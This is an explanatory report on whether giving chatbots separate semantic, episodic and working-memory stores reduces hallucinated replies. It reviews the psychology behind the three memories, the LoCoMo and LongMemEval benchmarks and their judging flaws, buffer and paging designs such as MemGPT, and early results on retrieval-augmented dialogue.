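# Semantic, Episodic and Working Memory in Conversational Agents, and Whether They Reduce Hallucinated Replies

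## The proposal to give chatbots human-like memory

A conversational agent is software that holds a conversation in natural language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. When the model writes a reply, it can draw on its parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training, and on the prompt, which is the text it reads at that moment. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window, measured in tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Something a user typed last week reaches the model today only if other software, called the agent's memory, saved it and puts it back into the prompt. Many engineers have borrowed the layout of this memory from psychology, with a semantic store for facts, an episodic store for past events, and a working-memory buffer for the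 current session.

Clay, Alonso and Mondragón argued in *Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents* (November 2023) for giving chatbots semantic, episodic and working memory. They hoped this would make replies more consistent and less often nonsensical. Most of the relevant experiments date from late 2025 and 2026.

Clay and colleagues sorted the agents of their day into two main families, retrieval and generative. A retrieval agent picks its reply from a bank that people wrote in advance. It scores each candidate against the user's message, and versions for longer dialogue also score it against every earlier utterance and add up the results. Each reply reads well by itself because a person wrote it, but the agent has no suitable reply on subjects the writers did not foresee. A generative agent writes every reply afresh, so it can respond to anything, but its replies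 may be vague, clumsy or senseless. Both families have trouble with context, and even the newer generative agents did worse when a conversation grew long or complicated.

The survey also describes how people treat a talking machine as a social partner and feel uneasy when it breaks the rules of conversation. The full proposal therefore combines the three memories with emotional mimicry and an ability to learn.

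Clay and colleagues describe the design in a few paragraphs at the end of the paper. A generative model writes the replies, and a knowledge base holds the semantic and episodic memory. The knowledge base passes context to the model so that the agent can maintain a persona and use what it has on record about the user. Working memory is a part of the knowledge base that holds information from the current session and processes it for later storage. New information enters the knowledge base through the user's messages and the agent's own replies, so a false statement in a reply can be stored and later retrieved as a memory. The paper does not specify which records to pass to the model, when to move a session's contents into long-term storage, or what to do when a new fact contradicts an old one.

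Clay and colleagues did not run an experiment. Their paper is a survey and a proposal, and it ends by noting that work on an implementation was under way. Its evidence concerns individual components. Clay and colleagues cite a dialogue system by Grassi and colleagues that chose topics from a hand-built map of concepts and was more coherent than both random topic selection and Replika, a commercial chatbot. They also cite a 2010 system by Sieber and Krenn that could comment on earlier interactions, though only on exchanges about facts. They proposed that the components would do more together than the sum of their separate effects, but no study they cite had tried the combination. One cited result even points the other way, since Logacheva and colleagues found that a system could hold a consistent persona and still converse badly.

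### What engineers take from psychology

The distinction between episodic and semantic memory comes from the psychologist Endel Tulving. By his own account, at a 1971 conference on memory in Pittsburgh he heard three papers on how people understand language, and concluded that the speakers meant something different by "memory" than psychologists had meant since the 1880s. The speakers were describing organised knowledge of words and concepts, while laboratory psychologists had been studying whether people could recall particular events, such as the appearance of a word on a list. In a 1972 chapter, Tulving called the first semantic memory and the second episodic memory.

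Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, quote the original definitions. Episodic memory stores information about "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space. Semantic memory is "a mental thesaurus", organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, without a record of how the person learned them. For example, most people know that Paris is in France but could not name the day they learned it.

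*MemMachine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copies the psychological distinction between episodic and semantic memory almost literally. It describes a memory system from the company MemVerge in which an episode is one turn of conversation, stored with its author, time and session. Semantic memory is a user profile, which might record that the user prefers vegetarian restaurants but not the conversation in which the preference came up. The meaning of "semantic" has changed over time. Tulving's 1972 definition concerned language, and Clay and colleagues meant knowledge of the world, whereas recent systems mostly store facts about one user. Such facts are harder to check. Anyone can look up a fact about Paris, but confirming that a user is a vegetarian requires the old conversation, and a semantic store modelled on human memory keeps no reference to it. Engineers can avoid this problem by linking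 each fact to the turn it came from, although the system then departs from the psychology.

The psychology supports two separate databases less strongly than the names "semantic" and "episodic" memory suggest. Renoult and Rugg recount that Tulving first offered the distinction as a "pre-theoretical position". He later argued for two functionally distinct systems, but always held that they overlap and interact. In 1972 he thought episodic memory was a more or less faithful record of experience, but by 1983 he accepted that much remembering is inaccurate and that memories are partly constructed during recall. An agent that keeps the exact text of old conversations has a more faithful record than people do. An agent that has a language model summarise each conversation and then discards the text is closer to human memory, including its faults.

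Working memory has a separate history. In 1974, Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed that people hold the information they need for a current task using a central executive, which directs attention, and two small short-term stores, one for speech and one for images. This model had no place to combine the contents of the two stores with each other and with long-term memory. In *The episodic buffer* (2000), Baddeley added a fourth component, a limited-capacity store that briefly binds information from the other parts into one episode. Despite its name, the episodic buffer is part of working memory, not Tulving's episodic memory. In *Awareness as the heart of working memory* (2026), Allen, Baddeley and Hitch renamed it the awareness buffer because they now see conscious access as its main function.

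Chatbot designs borrow the idea of a small, temporary store that brings the current conversation together with material from long-term storage, but they leave out consciousness. In the system of Wang and colleagues, this store holds a set number of recent turns and a summary of the session written by a language model, while older turns move to long-term storage. Human working memory is more selective. Allen and colleagues review experiments in which participants learned that some items in a set were worth more than others. Participants recalled the valuable items better and the rest worse, while the total recalled stayed the same. A buffer that keeps the latest turns selects by recency alone, so it drops an early mention of a user's allergy as readily as a greeting. Whether the chatbot can still use that information then depends on the summary and on retrieval from long-term storage.

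### Three claims, and the errors they concern

The proposal contains three claims that researchers can test separately.

1. Stored memory grounds replies. Clay and colleagues expected semantic and episodic memory to supply a consistent basis for what the model writes. The test is to put the same question to the same model with and without the stored records, and to see whether the replies agree with what the records contain.
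2. A working-memory buffer preserves the context of a session. Here the test is to refer back to something from many turns earlier, and to compare an agent that has the buffer with one that lacks it.
3. The combination reduces nonsensical or false output.

The claim about false output does not follow from the other two, because a model can receive the right record and still write something else, repeat a wrong record, or guess when no record exists. A test of the claim therefore has to count false statements, since a rise in correct answers is only indirect evidence. An agent with three memories will usually beat an agent with none on questions about last month's conversation, because only the first has the information. To show that dividing the memory helps, a researcher has to compare the three-memory agent with one that has the same conversation in a single undivided store.

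The word "nonsensical" also needs explaining. It entered the literature as a description of generative agents built on small networks before ChatGPT, which could produce replies that were generic, disfluent or unrelated to the question. Clay and colleagues conceded in 2023 that newer models wrote coherently and that this fault had faded. They also noted, from OpenAI's own description of ChatGPT, that the system gave plausible but wrong answers. Current models still have that second fault. They rarely write gibberish, but their false sentences read as smoothly as their true ones. Researchers call such sentences hallucinations, and it helps to distinguish several kinds when an agent has a memory.

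Suppose a user tells an agent in March that she lives in Leeds, tells it in May that she has moved to York, and asks it in June to help her find a dentist.

A factual hallucination is a false claim about the world in an agent's reply, such as a recommendation for a clinic in York that does not exist.

A faithfulness hallucination is a statement that the supplied text does not support, or contradicts. The prompt contains the message from May, and the agent lists dentists in Leeds anyway, or congratulates her on the new job that brought her to York when she never mentioned a job. (She may in fact have a new job. The statement is still unfaithful, because nothing in the text backs it.)

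A memory hallucination is a fabricated, wrong, conflicting or outdated record in the memory store. For example, the store may still list Leeds as a user's home after she has moved, or it may place her in New York because of an error in extraction, the step in which a language model turns dialogue into records. If the model follows such a record exactly, its reply will be wrong, but checking the reply only against the record won't reveal the error. Grounding replies in memory therefore helps only as far as the records are right. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the raw conversation, arguing that small errors build up when a language model repeatedly extracts and updates records. They are describing competitors' products, but the mechanism is plausible.

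An omission is a failure to store or return something the conversation contained, as when the store has no record of the move to York. Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. If the user asks for the name of her old dentist but never gave it, the agent should say it does not know. Memory could make abstention harder, because a relevant-looking record about dentists may lead the model to guess. It could also help, since a search that returns nothing is a fair sign that there is nothing to find.

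### The agents to compare

In the survey, Clay and colleagues used "retrieval agent" to mean one that returned a finished reply from a bank. Today "retrieval" nearly always means that software searches a body of text and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes the reply. The old criticism that retrieval agents have limited scope does not apply here, because the model can still respond to anything. The table lists the terms used from here on.

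| Agent | What it has to work with at the moment of reply |
|---|---|
| Response-selection agent | A bank of prewritten replies, from which it picks one |
| Purely generative agent | The model's parameters and the current prompt, with no external store |
| Full-context agent | The whole conversation history, as far as it fits in the context window |
| Raw-history retrieval | The passages of unaltered past conversation that best match the question |
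| Agent with separate memories | Records from a semantic and an episodic store, plus a working-memory buffer |

Response-selection agents have nearly disappeared from the research. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) makes a typical recent comparison, testing its own two systems against a full-context agent, a raw-history retrieval agent, and three memory products, LangMem, Zep and Mem0. The retrieval agent cuts the dialogue into pieces of 4,096 tokens and finds the relevant ones by dense retrieval. A neural network turns each piece, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software returns the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. This method is fairly crude, because a piece of that size can hold a lot of unrelated talk. Better versions search smaller units. The system of Wang and colleagues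 searches single sentences of raw conversation and returns the turns around them, and it answered 93.0% of one standard question set correctly.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Most testing uses two sets of questions. In both, the agent receives a long conversation spanning many sessions and then answers questions about it.

In 2024, Maharana and colleagues published LoCoMo, a collection of conversations between pairs of invented people. Software generated the conversations from character descriptions and timelines of events, and human annotators checked and edited them. The original collection had 50 conversations, but researchers mostly use a released set of ten. *ENGRAM* (2025), whose system descends from the 2023 design, reports that each of the ten has about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens over as many as 32 sessions. The usual score is based on 1,540 questions, which *ContextFact* (2026) breaks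 down by type. Of these, 841 are single-hop questions, which ask for one fact, and 282 are multi-hop questions, which require the agent to combine several. Another 321 concern dates and the order of events, and 96 "open-domain" questions connect the conversation with general knowledge.

LoCoMo also has a fifth category, adversarial questions, which try to lure the agent into a wrong answer. The correct response is to recognise that the conversation does not support an answer. The docs.rs documentation for *recallbench 0.3.0*, a testing tool, puts the full set at 1,986 questions, which leaves 446 in this category, more than a fifth of the total. Most studies drop them. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that most rival methods do not support the setting and that such questions mainly test whether a system can spot the unanswerable, which the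 paper distinguishes from memory and reasoning. Dropping them is sensible in a study of recall, but it removes the questions that matter most for finding out whether memory reduces hallucination. *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) does keep them, alongside the single-hop and temporal questions, and tests on 519 questions from three conversations after training on the other seven.

Since a correct answer can be worded in many ways, researchers have a second language model mark it right or wrong against a reference answer. This LLM judge is often gpt-4o-mini, an older, cheap model. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) examined how well this works and found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. One reference answer specifies a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a picture caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name comes from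 an annotator's search for a stock photo, which memory systems never receive, so an agent that relies on what it was given loses the point. In 24 cases the reference answer attributes a statement to the wrong speaker. The auditors also wrote a wrong answer on the right topic for every question, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught a wrong name or date about 89% of the time, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the answers that named the right subject and left out every detail. The auditors estimate that a perfect system would score about 93.6%. Differences of a few points near that score, or between two systems that give vague answers, mean very little.

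Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *LongMemEval* around conversations between a user and an assistant, which are closer to how people use chatbots. They wrote 500 questions by hand, starting from a language model's proposals, of which they kept about one in twenty. For each fact that a question depends on, they had two language models act out a conversation in which the user reveals the fact indirectly. For example, a user who has just bought a car asks about car insurance instead of announcing the purchase. People then edited roughly 70% of these sessions. The researchers hid the sessions among unrelated ones and dated them all. The standard version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens of history for each question. The larger LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

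The five abilities tested are extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated facts, and abstention. *ContextFact* counts 133 questions in LongMemEval-S that need several sessions, 133 that concern time, and 78 that depend on a fact that changed. The remaining 156 need only one session: 70 ask about something the user mentioned, 56 ask about something the assistant wrote, and 30 call for a reply that fits the user's preferences. This count does not list abstention questions separately. Wu and colleagues made them by giving false premises to 30 questions of the other types, so that the correct response is to decline. They make up 6% of the set, so an agent that never declined to answer could still score 94%.

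LongMemEval uses GPT-4o as its judge, with a separate prompt for each type of question, and Wu and colleagues report that it agrees with human experts more than 97% of the time. That is better support than LoCoMo's judge has, though agreement with experts is an easier test than a batch of answers written to deceive the judge. The weakness of LongMemEval-S is that its histories are short enough for newer models to read in full. As penfieldlabs points out, models of early 2026 could read 200,000 to a million tokens at once, so an agent can attempt every question without a memory system. This approach worked less well when the set was new. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant sessions and 60.6% when given the full history.

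In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested two commercial chatbots that stored facts about their users. People typed in short chat histories of three to six sessions, then asked 97 questions. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, answered 57.7% correctly, while the same model answered 91.8% correctly when it could read the conversations directly. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on. Coze, also running on GPT-4o, answered 33.0% correctly and often failed to record what users had revealed indirectly.

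Those are omissions, and a plain accuracy score cannot distinguish them from inventions. When the memory store has lost a fact, one agent may reply that it does not know and another may make up an answer, and on an ordinary question the judge marks both wrong. An agent with a better memory will score higher on either set, whether its remaining mistakes are admissions of ignorance or confident falsehoods.

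## Working memory and the current session

Milosevic (2026), in *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents*, describes one of the simplest working-memory buffers. The agent assists scientists, who may talk to it for months, and it keeps the last ten messages word for word. Each new message replaces the oldest. The software puts the ten messages into the prompt with a written profile of the research so far, and the model replies from both. In the background, a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the buffer, the latest exchange and the existing profile, then rewrites the profile. Its instructions are to keep the newer value if a message contradicts the profile.

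Milosevic calls the ten messages an "episodic buffer" and the profile "neocortical memory", which this report calls a working-memory buffer and a semantic store. The agent has no episodic store, so once a message leaves the buffer, its wording is lost and only what GPT-4o-mini wrote into the profile remains. In most of the experiments, the profile update ran once every ten messages to save computation. Because the buffer also holds ten messages, each message was available for roughly one update before it was dropped.

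### Windows, summaries and paging

An agent can drop old messages, leaving a sliding window of recent ones, or have a language model compress them into a running summary. Cherif (2026) tested both methods in *AgentMemBench* on 200 LoCoMo questions, along with dense retrieval over single turns. The main measure was how often the top five items in memory came from the session that held the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A window of 16 turns scored 0.000, as expected when the conversations run to 19 sessions or more. The summary method, which compressed every eight turns and kept the last four in full, scored 0.005, and retrieval scored 0.573. Retrieval also produced replies with the most word overlap with the reference answers, at 0.112, compared with 0.045 for the window and 0.046 for the summaries. The low overlap across all methods is partly explained by the small model (7 billion parameters),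 which was the same for each.

The window did much better on shorter conversations. In dialogues about government documents, split into about four segments each, it found the right segment 75.8% of the time, compared with 93.9% for retrieval. The LLM judge rated the window's replies as more faithful to the supplied text than retrieval's, 0.439 to 0.369. On a set of five-session chats, it rated retrieval's replies as more faithful, 0.404 to 0.250. These faithfulness scores are rough because the judge was the same small model that wrote the replies.

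A third design gives the model control over what stays in the prompt. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, took the idea from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine does. The prompt has three parts:

- fixed instructions, which explain the memory system to the model
- a block of notes about the user and the agent's persona, which the model can edit
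- a queue of recent messages, headed by a summary of those that have left it

When the prompt reaches about 70% of the context window, the software inserts a warning, and the model can copy anything important into the notes or an external archive. At 100%, the software removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth, and has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed text. The removed messages stay in a database, which the model can search with a command. It can chain several commands before replying, for example to page through search results.

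Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 92.5% correctly with MemGPT and 32.1% without it. That gap overstates the benefit of paging, because plain GPT-4 received only a lossy summary. Each session had about a dozen messages, and Packer and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's window could hold about 140, so the whole history would probably have fitted. The experiment shows that searchable original text beats a summary, but it doesn't compare MemGPT with a model given the full history.

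Cherif similarly found that a MemGPT-style agent scored 0.560 on the LoCoMo recall test, almost the same as plain retrieval, and attributes this to the agent's archive, which is itself a dense retrieval store. The design's weak point is the model's judgement about what to move. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes "memory blindness", in which an agent archives a fact but never searches for it because nothing in its prompt shows that the fact exists. Milosevic's design avoids this reliance on the replying model by updating the profile automatically, though Milosevic did not test the two systems against each other.

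MemGPT is now the Letta platform, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists several successors that also borrow from operating systems. One of them, HiAgent, divides working memory by subgoal instead of by age, which is closer to the selective human memory that psychologists describe.

### Pronouns and current values

Suppose a user writes, "Run it again with the other one." Dense retrieval looks for passages close in meaning to that sentence, which means little by itself, so the search may return other requests to rerun something. The message that names "the other one" might be two turns back and look nothing like the query. A model that can read the last few messages doesn't need to search for it.

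Milosevic tested this with 30 tasks in which the agent had to work out what a pronoun or similar phrase referred to. The agent with the buffer and profile got all 30 right, as did a full-context agent. An agent with only retrieval got 14 right (46.7%). An LLM judge also scored the replies' quality out of ten, giving the buffer agent 9.20, the full-context agent 9.13 and the retrieval agent 6.10.

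Similarity search can also return an outdated value when a question asks for the current one. In one of Milosevic's simulated conversations, a researcher sets the threshold for statistical significance at p < 0.05, then tightens it to p < 0.01 and finally to p < 0.001. All three statements closely match the question "What is the current significance threshold?" Similarity search does not rank newer statements higher, and it returned the value from message 20 when the current one was in message 115.

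To see how widely this held, Milosevic asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 120 questions of six types, testing each model with both kinds of memory. The table gives the range across the models.

| Type of question | Buffer and profile | Retrieval only |
|---|---|---|
| Recent state | 65–90% | 0–10% |
| Historical facts | 25–40% | 60–85% |
| Long-term memory | 30–50% | 75–85% |
| Contradictory updates | 10–30% | 0–5% |
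| Order of events | 20–25% | 0–5% |
| Combining several facts | 19–55% | 0–10% |
| All questions | 31–48% | 23–33% |

The buffer agent does much better than the other agent on recent state but much worse on anything old. Neither does well overall, and the best result was 47.5%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the buffer and profile. Even with the buffer, the models got at least 70% of the questions about contradictory updates wrong, although the profile's rule of keeping the newest value is meant for these cases.

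### Longer conversations and a growing profile

Milosevic also ran simulated research conversations of up to 15,000 messages, with GPT-4o writing the replies. Each length had five conversations and four questions about each, or 20 questions in total, so one answer changes the score by five percentage points.

| Messages | Full context | Buffer and profile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% ± 20.8 | 85% ± 17.1 |
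| 1,000 | 75% ± 20.8 | 75% ± 20.8 |
| 4,000 | 40% ± 23.5 | 70% ± 22.0 |
| 7,500 | 50% ± 24.0 | 80% ± 19.2 |
| 10,000 | crashed | 85% ± 17.1 |
| 15,000 | crashed | 70% ± 22.0 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they overlap at every length where both agents worked. Pooling the results for 4,000 and 7,500 messages gives 18 of 40 for full context and 30 of 40 for the buffer agent, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. However, the questions came from only a few conversations, so they are not 40 independent trials. At 10,000 messages the full-context agent returned an error because the history exceeded GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens. A model with a larger window would have returned an answer, whether or not it was correct.

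Milosevic concludes that full context begins to fail at about 2,000 messages, or 40,000 tokens, and suggests that models with million-token windows would degrade at 200,000 to 300,000 tokens. The second estimate is a guess, because the study has no data on such models.

The prompt in this design does not stay small. A straight line fits its growth well:

tokens = 3.03 × messages + 78.5

At 3.03 tokens per message plus 78.5, the line predicts 3,108.5 tokens for 1,000 messages and 30,378.5 for 10,000. Milosevic measured 3,128 ± 220 and 30,096 ± 396, so both predictions are within 1% of the measurement. Raw messages take between 12 and 20 tokens each, based on figures in different parts of the paper, so the profile fills the window about four to seven times more slowly than the full history would. If the line held beyond that range, the profile would reach 128,000 tokens after roughly 42,000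 messages.

A steadily growing profile may still lack most of the facts it should have kept. Milosevic tested this by asking for such facts from 15 conversations of 28 to 43 messages. Accuracy was 23.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the profile, 23.8% with the larger GPT-4o, and 16.0% for a version that had to fill in a fixed structure. Milosevic blames the instructions more than the model, since they don't distinguish facts worth keeping from passing procedural detail. That is plausible, but the test compares only two models from one family and no other free-text prompt, so it can't establish the cause.

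### What the study shows about a buffer

The agent scores 24% on stored facts but 70% to 85% on long conversations, which is unexpected. Milosevic's explanation is that about 75% of the questions in a realistic workload concern recent matters, which the buffer can answer alone. If so, a ten-message window with no profile might have scored close to 75% on the long conversations. The study did not include such an agent, so its results cannot show how much the profile contributed.

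Milosevic also did not test retrieval plus the last ten messages. The retrieval agent answers without the recent conversation, which few designers of a real chatbot would leave out. The 30 reference tasks therefore show that an agent needs the latest wording in its prompt, but they are not evidence that the wording has to be kept in a separate store, because full context supplied it equally well.

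The retrieval was also basic. It cut the conversation into chunks of 500 tokens and returned the five closest, with no preference for recent ones. The threshold example suggests a conversation of little more than 115 messages. At 12 to 20 tokens a message, that comes to at most about 2,300 tokens, and five chunks would cover nearly all of it. The model may well have had the current threshold in its prompt with no means of telling which value was newest. If that is what happened, attaching dates to the chunks might have fixed much of the problem without any buffer. (Stronger retrieval systems come up later.)

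Language models generated the conversations, all on biomedical research, and Milosevic acknowledges that real scientists may ask different questions. The six models answered the same questions, about 20 of each type. Their agreement is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the model, but weaker evidence that it would hold for other questions.

The study provides little evidence about hallucination because it scored factual replies only by whether they contained the expected text. Milosevic also did not sort the profile's errors into omissions, distortions and inventions.

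### Losing track with everything in view

A buffer is meant to keep the current session in the model's context. Since 2025, several experiments have shown that models make mistakes even when they can read the whole session.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took tasks that models can do from a single message and split the instructions across several messages. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long he will take, then adds the other details one message at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting the instructions lowered average performance from 90% to 65%. The models tended to guess at missing details and offer a full solution too early, then rely on that solution when the real details arrived.

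Newer models do the same. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had simulated users reveal details, revise them and switch to related tasks, with six such changes over seven turns. On school maths problems, GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 98.0% to 82.0%. Scores for writing database queries fell less, from 80% to 71% for GPT-5.5 and from 75% to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Switching tasks lowered scores the most. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% on the maths problems when users only switched tasks, compared with 97.0% when they only revised details.

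Revisions and rejections caused more trouble in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7% when one message contained the whole task and 55.4% when the user spread it over several. When the user also proposed a change and then rejected it, for example by asking about buying two bags instead of four and then deciding to stay with four, accuracy fell to 47.4%, even though the correct answer had not changed. Of the new errors, 59.6% contained the rejected value. Chen and colleagues describe this as the models treating whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect.

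This is the same problem as with the significance threshold, except that here the model has every message in order. A word-for-word buffer would supply the same text, with the rejected and valid values a few lines apart. It could even do harm by keeping the rejected proposal.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, studied standing instructions, such as a request for exactly three bullet points in every answer. After each failure, they went back to the same point in the conversation and asked the model to state the rule. The model stated it correctly in 70 of 79 failures (88.6%). In those cases the model had access to the rule but did not apply it, so better storage alone would not have helped.

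Their figures also show that models don't always get much worse over long sessions. Average success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, and one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. In a separate test of the other six models, compliance was still 90.3% at turn 50. The rules didn't change during these tests, which may be why the results look so much better than those of Chen and colleagues.

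It is less clear how often any of this affects real users. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) examined 1,875 conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, chosen from a pool flagged as likely problematic. About 34% contained one of six multi-turn failures that the researchers identified. The rate in ordinary use is presumably lower.

### Restating what is in force

If the model has the text but misjudges which parts still apply, a more useful buffer would hold the current state of the request. Tack and colleagues tested an ideal version, in which the software restated the user's exact current request at every turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model got the task in one message. That recovers two-thirds of the loss, but a real agent would have to work out the current request itself. GPT-5.1 could do so 96% of the time after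 two revisions and 82% after two task switches.

Zhu and Yuan got a similar gain by putting the standing rule back at the front of the prompt, which recovered 62% of the lost compliance using 13% more tokens. When the user changed the rule but the software kept repeating the old one, the models followed the outdated rule in 74.3% of cases. This fell to zero when the software updated its record. This kind of buffer therefore depends on accurate updates, and Milosevic's 24% for stored facts suggests that automatic updating can be poor.

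### Larger context windows

When Packer and colleagues built MemGPT, many models could read only a few dozen messages, so agents needed some kind of buffer. A current model can read most single sessions in full. The best-known objection to relying on this ability is the "lost in the middle" effect, which Nelson Liu and colleagues documented in 2024. Models used information near the beginning or end of a long prompt better than information in between. *SeDT* (2026) applies this finding to conversation, where models neglect the middle turns, which may contain important conditions. Using a short buffer and a compact profile instead of the full session leaves less text in the middle of the prompt.

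The effect seems to depend heavily on the model. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants that handle images and text, found that GPT-5 kept 94.0% of its correct answers at a depth of 80,000 tokens, while the open models lost far more. Milosevic's own tests also offer little support for the effect. GPT-4o always found a fact hidden in the middle of 10,000 filler messages, but found a fact at the end only 66% of the time. It lost facts in the middle only in much longer histories, which the software had truncated to make them fit.

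A better reason to shorten the prompt is that much of a conversation doesn't help with the next reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real chat logs with different amounts of history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often matched or beat the full history, according to an LLM judge, and keeping only the last exchange often did as well. Both used about an eighth of the text. Removing all history made the replies clearly worse. About 36% of the users' follow-up messages made sense alone, which helps explain why so little context was enough. Cherif's summaries failed on LoCoMo because its questions ask about details from many sessions ago, which users seldom do in ordinary chats.

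Huang and colleagues also found that 104 of 729 turns (14.3%) contained errors that came from the model's earlier replies. One user asked for clustering code that used UMAP, a method for reducing data to fewer dimensions, then asked for a similar method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. In 27 turns, the model repeated a false fact from one of its earlier replies. A buffer that stores the agent's replies word for word, or a full-context prompt, can therefore spread a hallucination through the rest of the session.

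When Huang and colleagues replaced the agent's old replies with unrelated text of the same length, every error they retested disappeared. This was partly inevitable, since a model can't copy a mistake that is no longer there, but it shows that length alone did not cause the errors. A larger context window would not prevent them. Leaving out or summarising the agent's replies might, but it could also remove something the user refers to later.

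Cost is another reason to keep prompts short. Milosevic estimates that, at GPT-4o's prices, a 1,000-message conversation costs $8.80 with the buffer and profile and $50.00 with the full history.

For a single session of ordinary length, a large context window already supplies the recent wording, as a sliding buffer would. A separate buffer is worth having when it saves money or leaves out text that would mislead the model. Training may reduce the second benefit. Without adding a memory system, *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models on their own answers to single-message versions of tasks, and recovered 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost when the instructions came in pieces.

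## Semantic memory as a store of world and persona knowledge

If a user asks a chatbot when a footballer was born and nobody has mentioned the date in the conversation, neither a working-memory buffer nor a complete transcript can supply it. Clay and colleagues used semantic memory for such facts. By this they meant general knowledge of the world, not facts about the user, which is a later sense of the term.

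A store of world knowledge is built before the first message. Its builders can load an encyclopaedia and use the same copy for every user. Its typical faults are missing and outdated information. A store of facts about a user, by contrast, starts empty and depends on the language model that fills it.

An agent's knowledge of its persona, the character it plays, is also available before the conversation starts. The store alone defines what is true of an invented character, but readers can check its entries on a historical person against biographies and letters.

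### From a question to a grounded reply

Builders usually store the facts as passages or triples. Passages are short pieces of ordinary text, such as paragraphs from Wikipedia. A triple reduces a fact to a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Thierry Henry, born in, 1977), and many triples together form a knowledge graph. Software can look up or replace one triple without changing the rest, but somebody has to define the relations, and facts with qualifications seldom fit. Passages keep the qualifications and need little preparation. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) reports that systems that searched plain text had by then overtaken those that used graph structure at answering open questions.

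The agent first needs a search query, and the user's latest message alone is often a poor one. Shuster and colleagues found that searching with only the last turn gave much worse results on every measure than searching with the whole conversation. But old topics in a long conversation can skew the search, so later designs have the language model write a new query.

The search gives each passage a score. In one of the early methods, RAG-Sequence (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), these scores serve as weights, and the probability of a reply is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

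P(reply | dialogue) = Σ P(passage | dialogue) × P(reply | dialogue, passage)

The first factor comes from the search and the second from the language model. Suppose the search gives a weight of 0.7 to a biography of Henry and 0.3 to a page about another player. The model gives the reply "1977" a probability of 0.9 when it reads the biography and 0.1 when it reads the other page. The total probability of "1977" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Swapping the two weights would lower it to 0.34, with the same model and the same passages. Current chatbots mostly skip the weighting and put all the passages into one prompt, but a bad search still lowers the chance of a right answer.

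A semantic memory store can compensate for an error in the model's parameters without retraining. The model might give a wrong year on its own, but including the right year in its prompt makes a correct answer more likely. Models sometimes ignore correct evidence, however.

The store may be wrong or out of date. One of Shuster and colleagues' systems wrote that Henry was the current manager of the club Monaco. He had left by then, but their copy of Wikipedia still listed him as manager. In their Stanford lecture *Knowledge Assistants Grounded on Free Text*, Lam and Semnani describe a wrong reply based on accurate text. In March 2023, a chatbot retrieved a December 2022 article about award nominations and wrote that a series "is expected to win" a prize in January 2023. They fixed this by putting the current date into every prompt.

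The store may also contain nothing relevant, in which case the model answers from its parameters. Lam and Semnani tried Microsoft's Bing Chat, which searches the web and cites its sources, on questions from the StackExchange forums. In nine of ten tests, the answer included claims that the citations did not support. They found this especially likely when the search returned nothing useful. A poor query has the same effect even when the store contains the answer.

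### Retrieval in chatbots from 2021 to 2023

Shuster and colleagues at Facebook gave dialogue models access to all of Wikipedia. Their test conversations came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of two-person chats in which one person could look things up. The base model was BART-Large, which has 400 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Researchers from the same lab read 100 replies from each system, all on topics absent from the training data, and marked whether each reply contained something false and whether it contained some correct knowledge.

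| System | Passages retrieved | Some false content | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large alone | none | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
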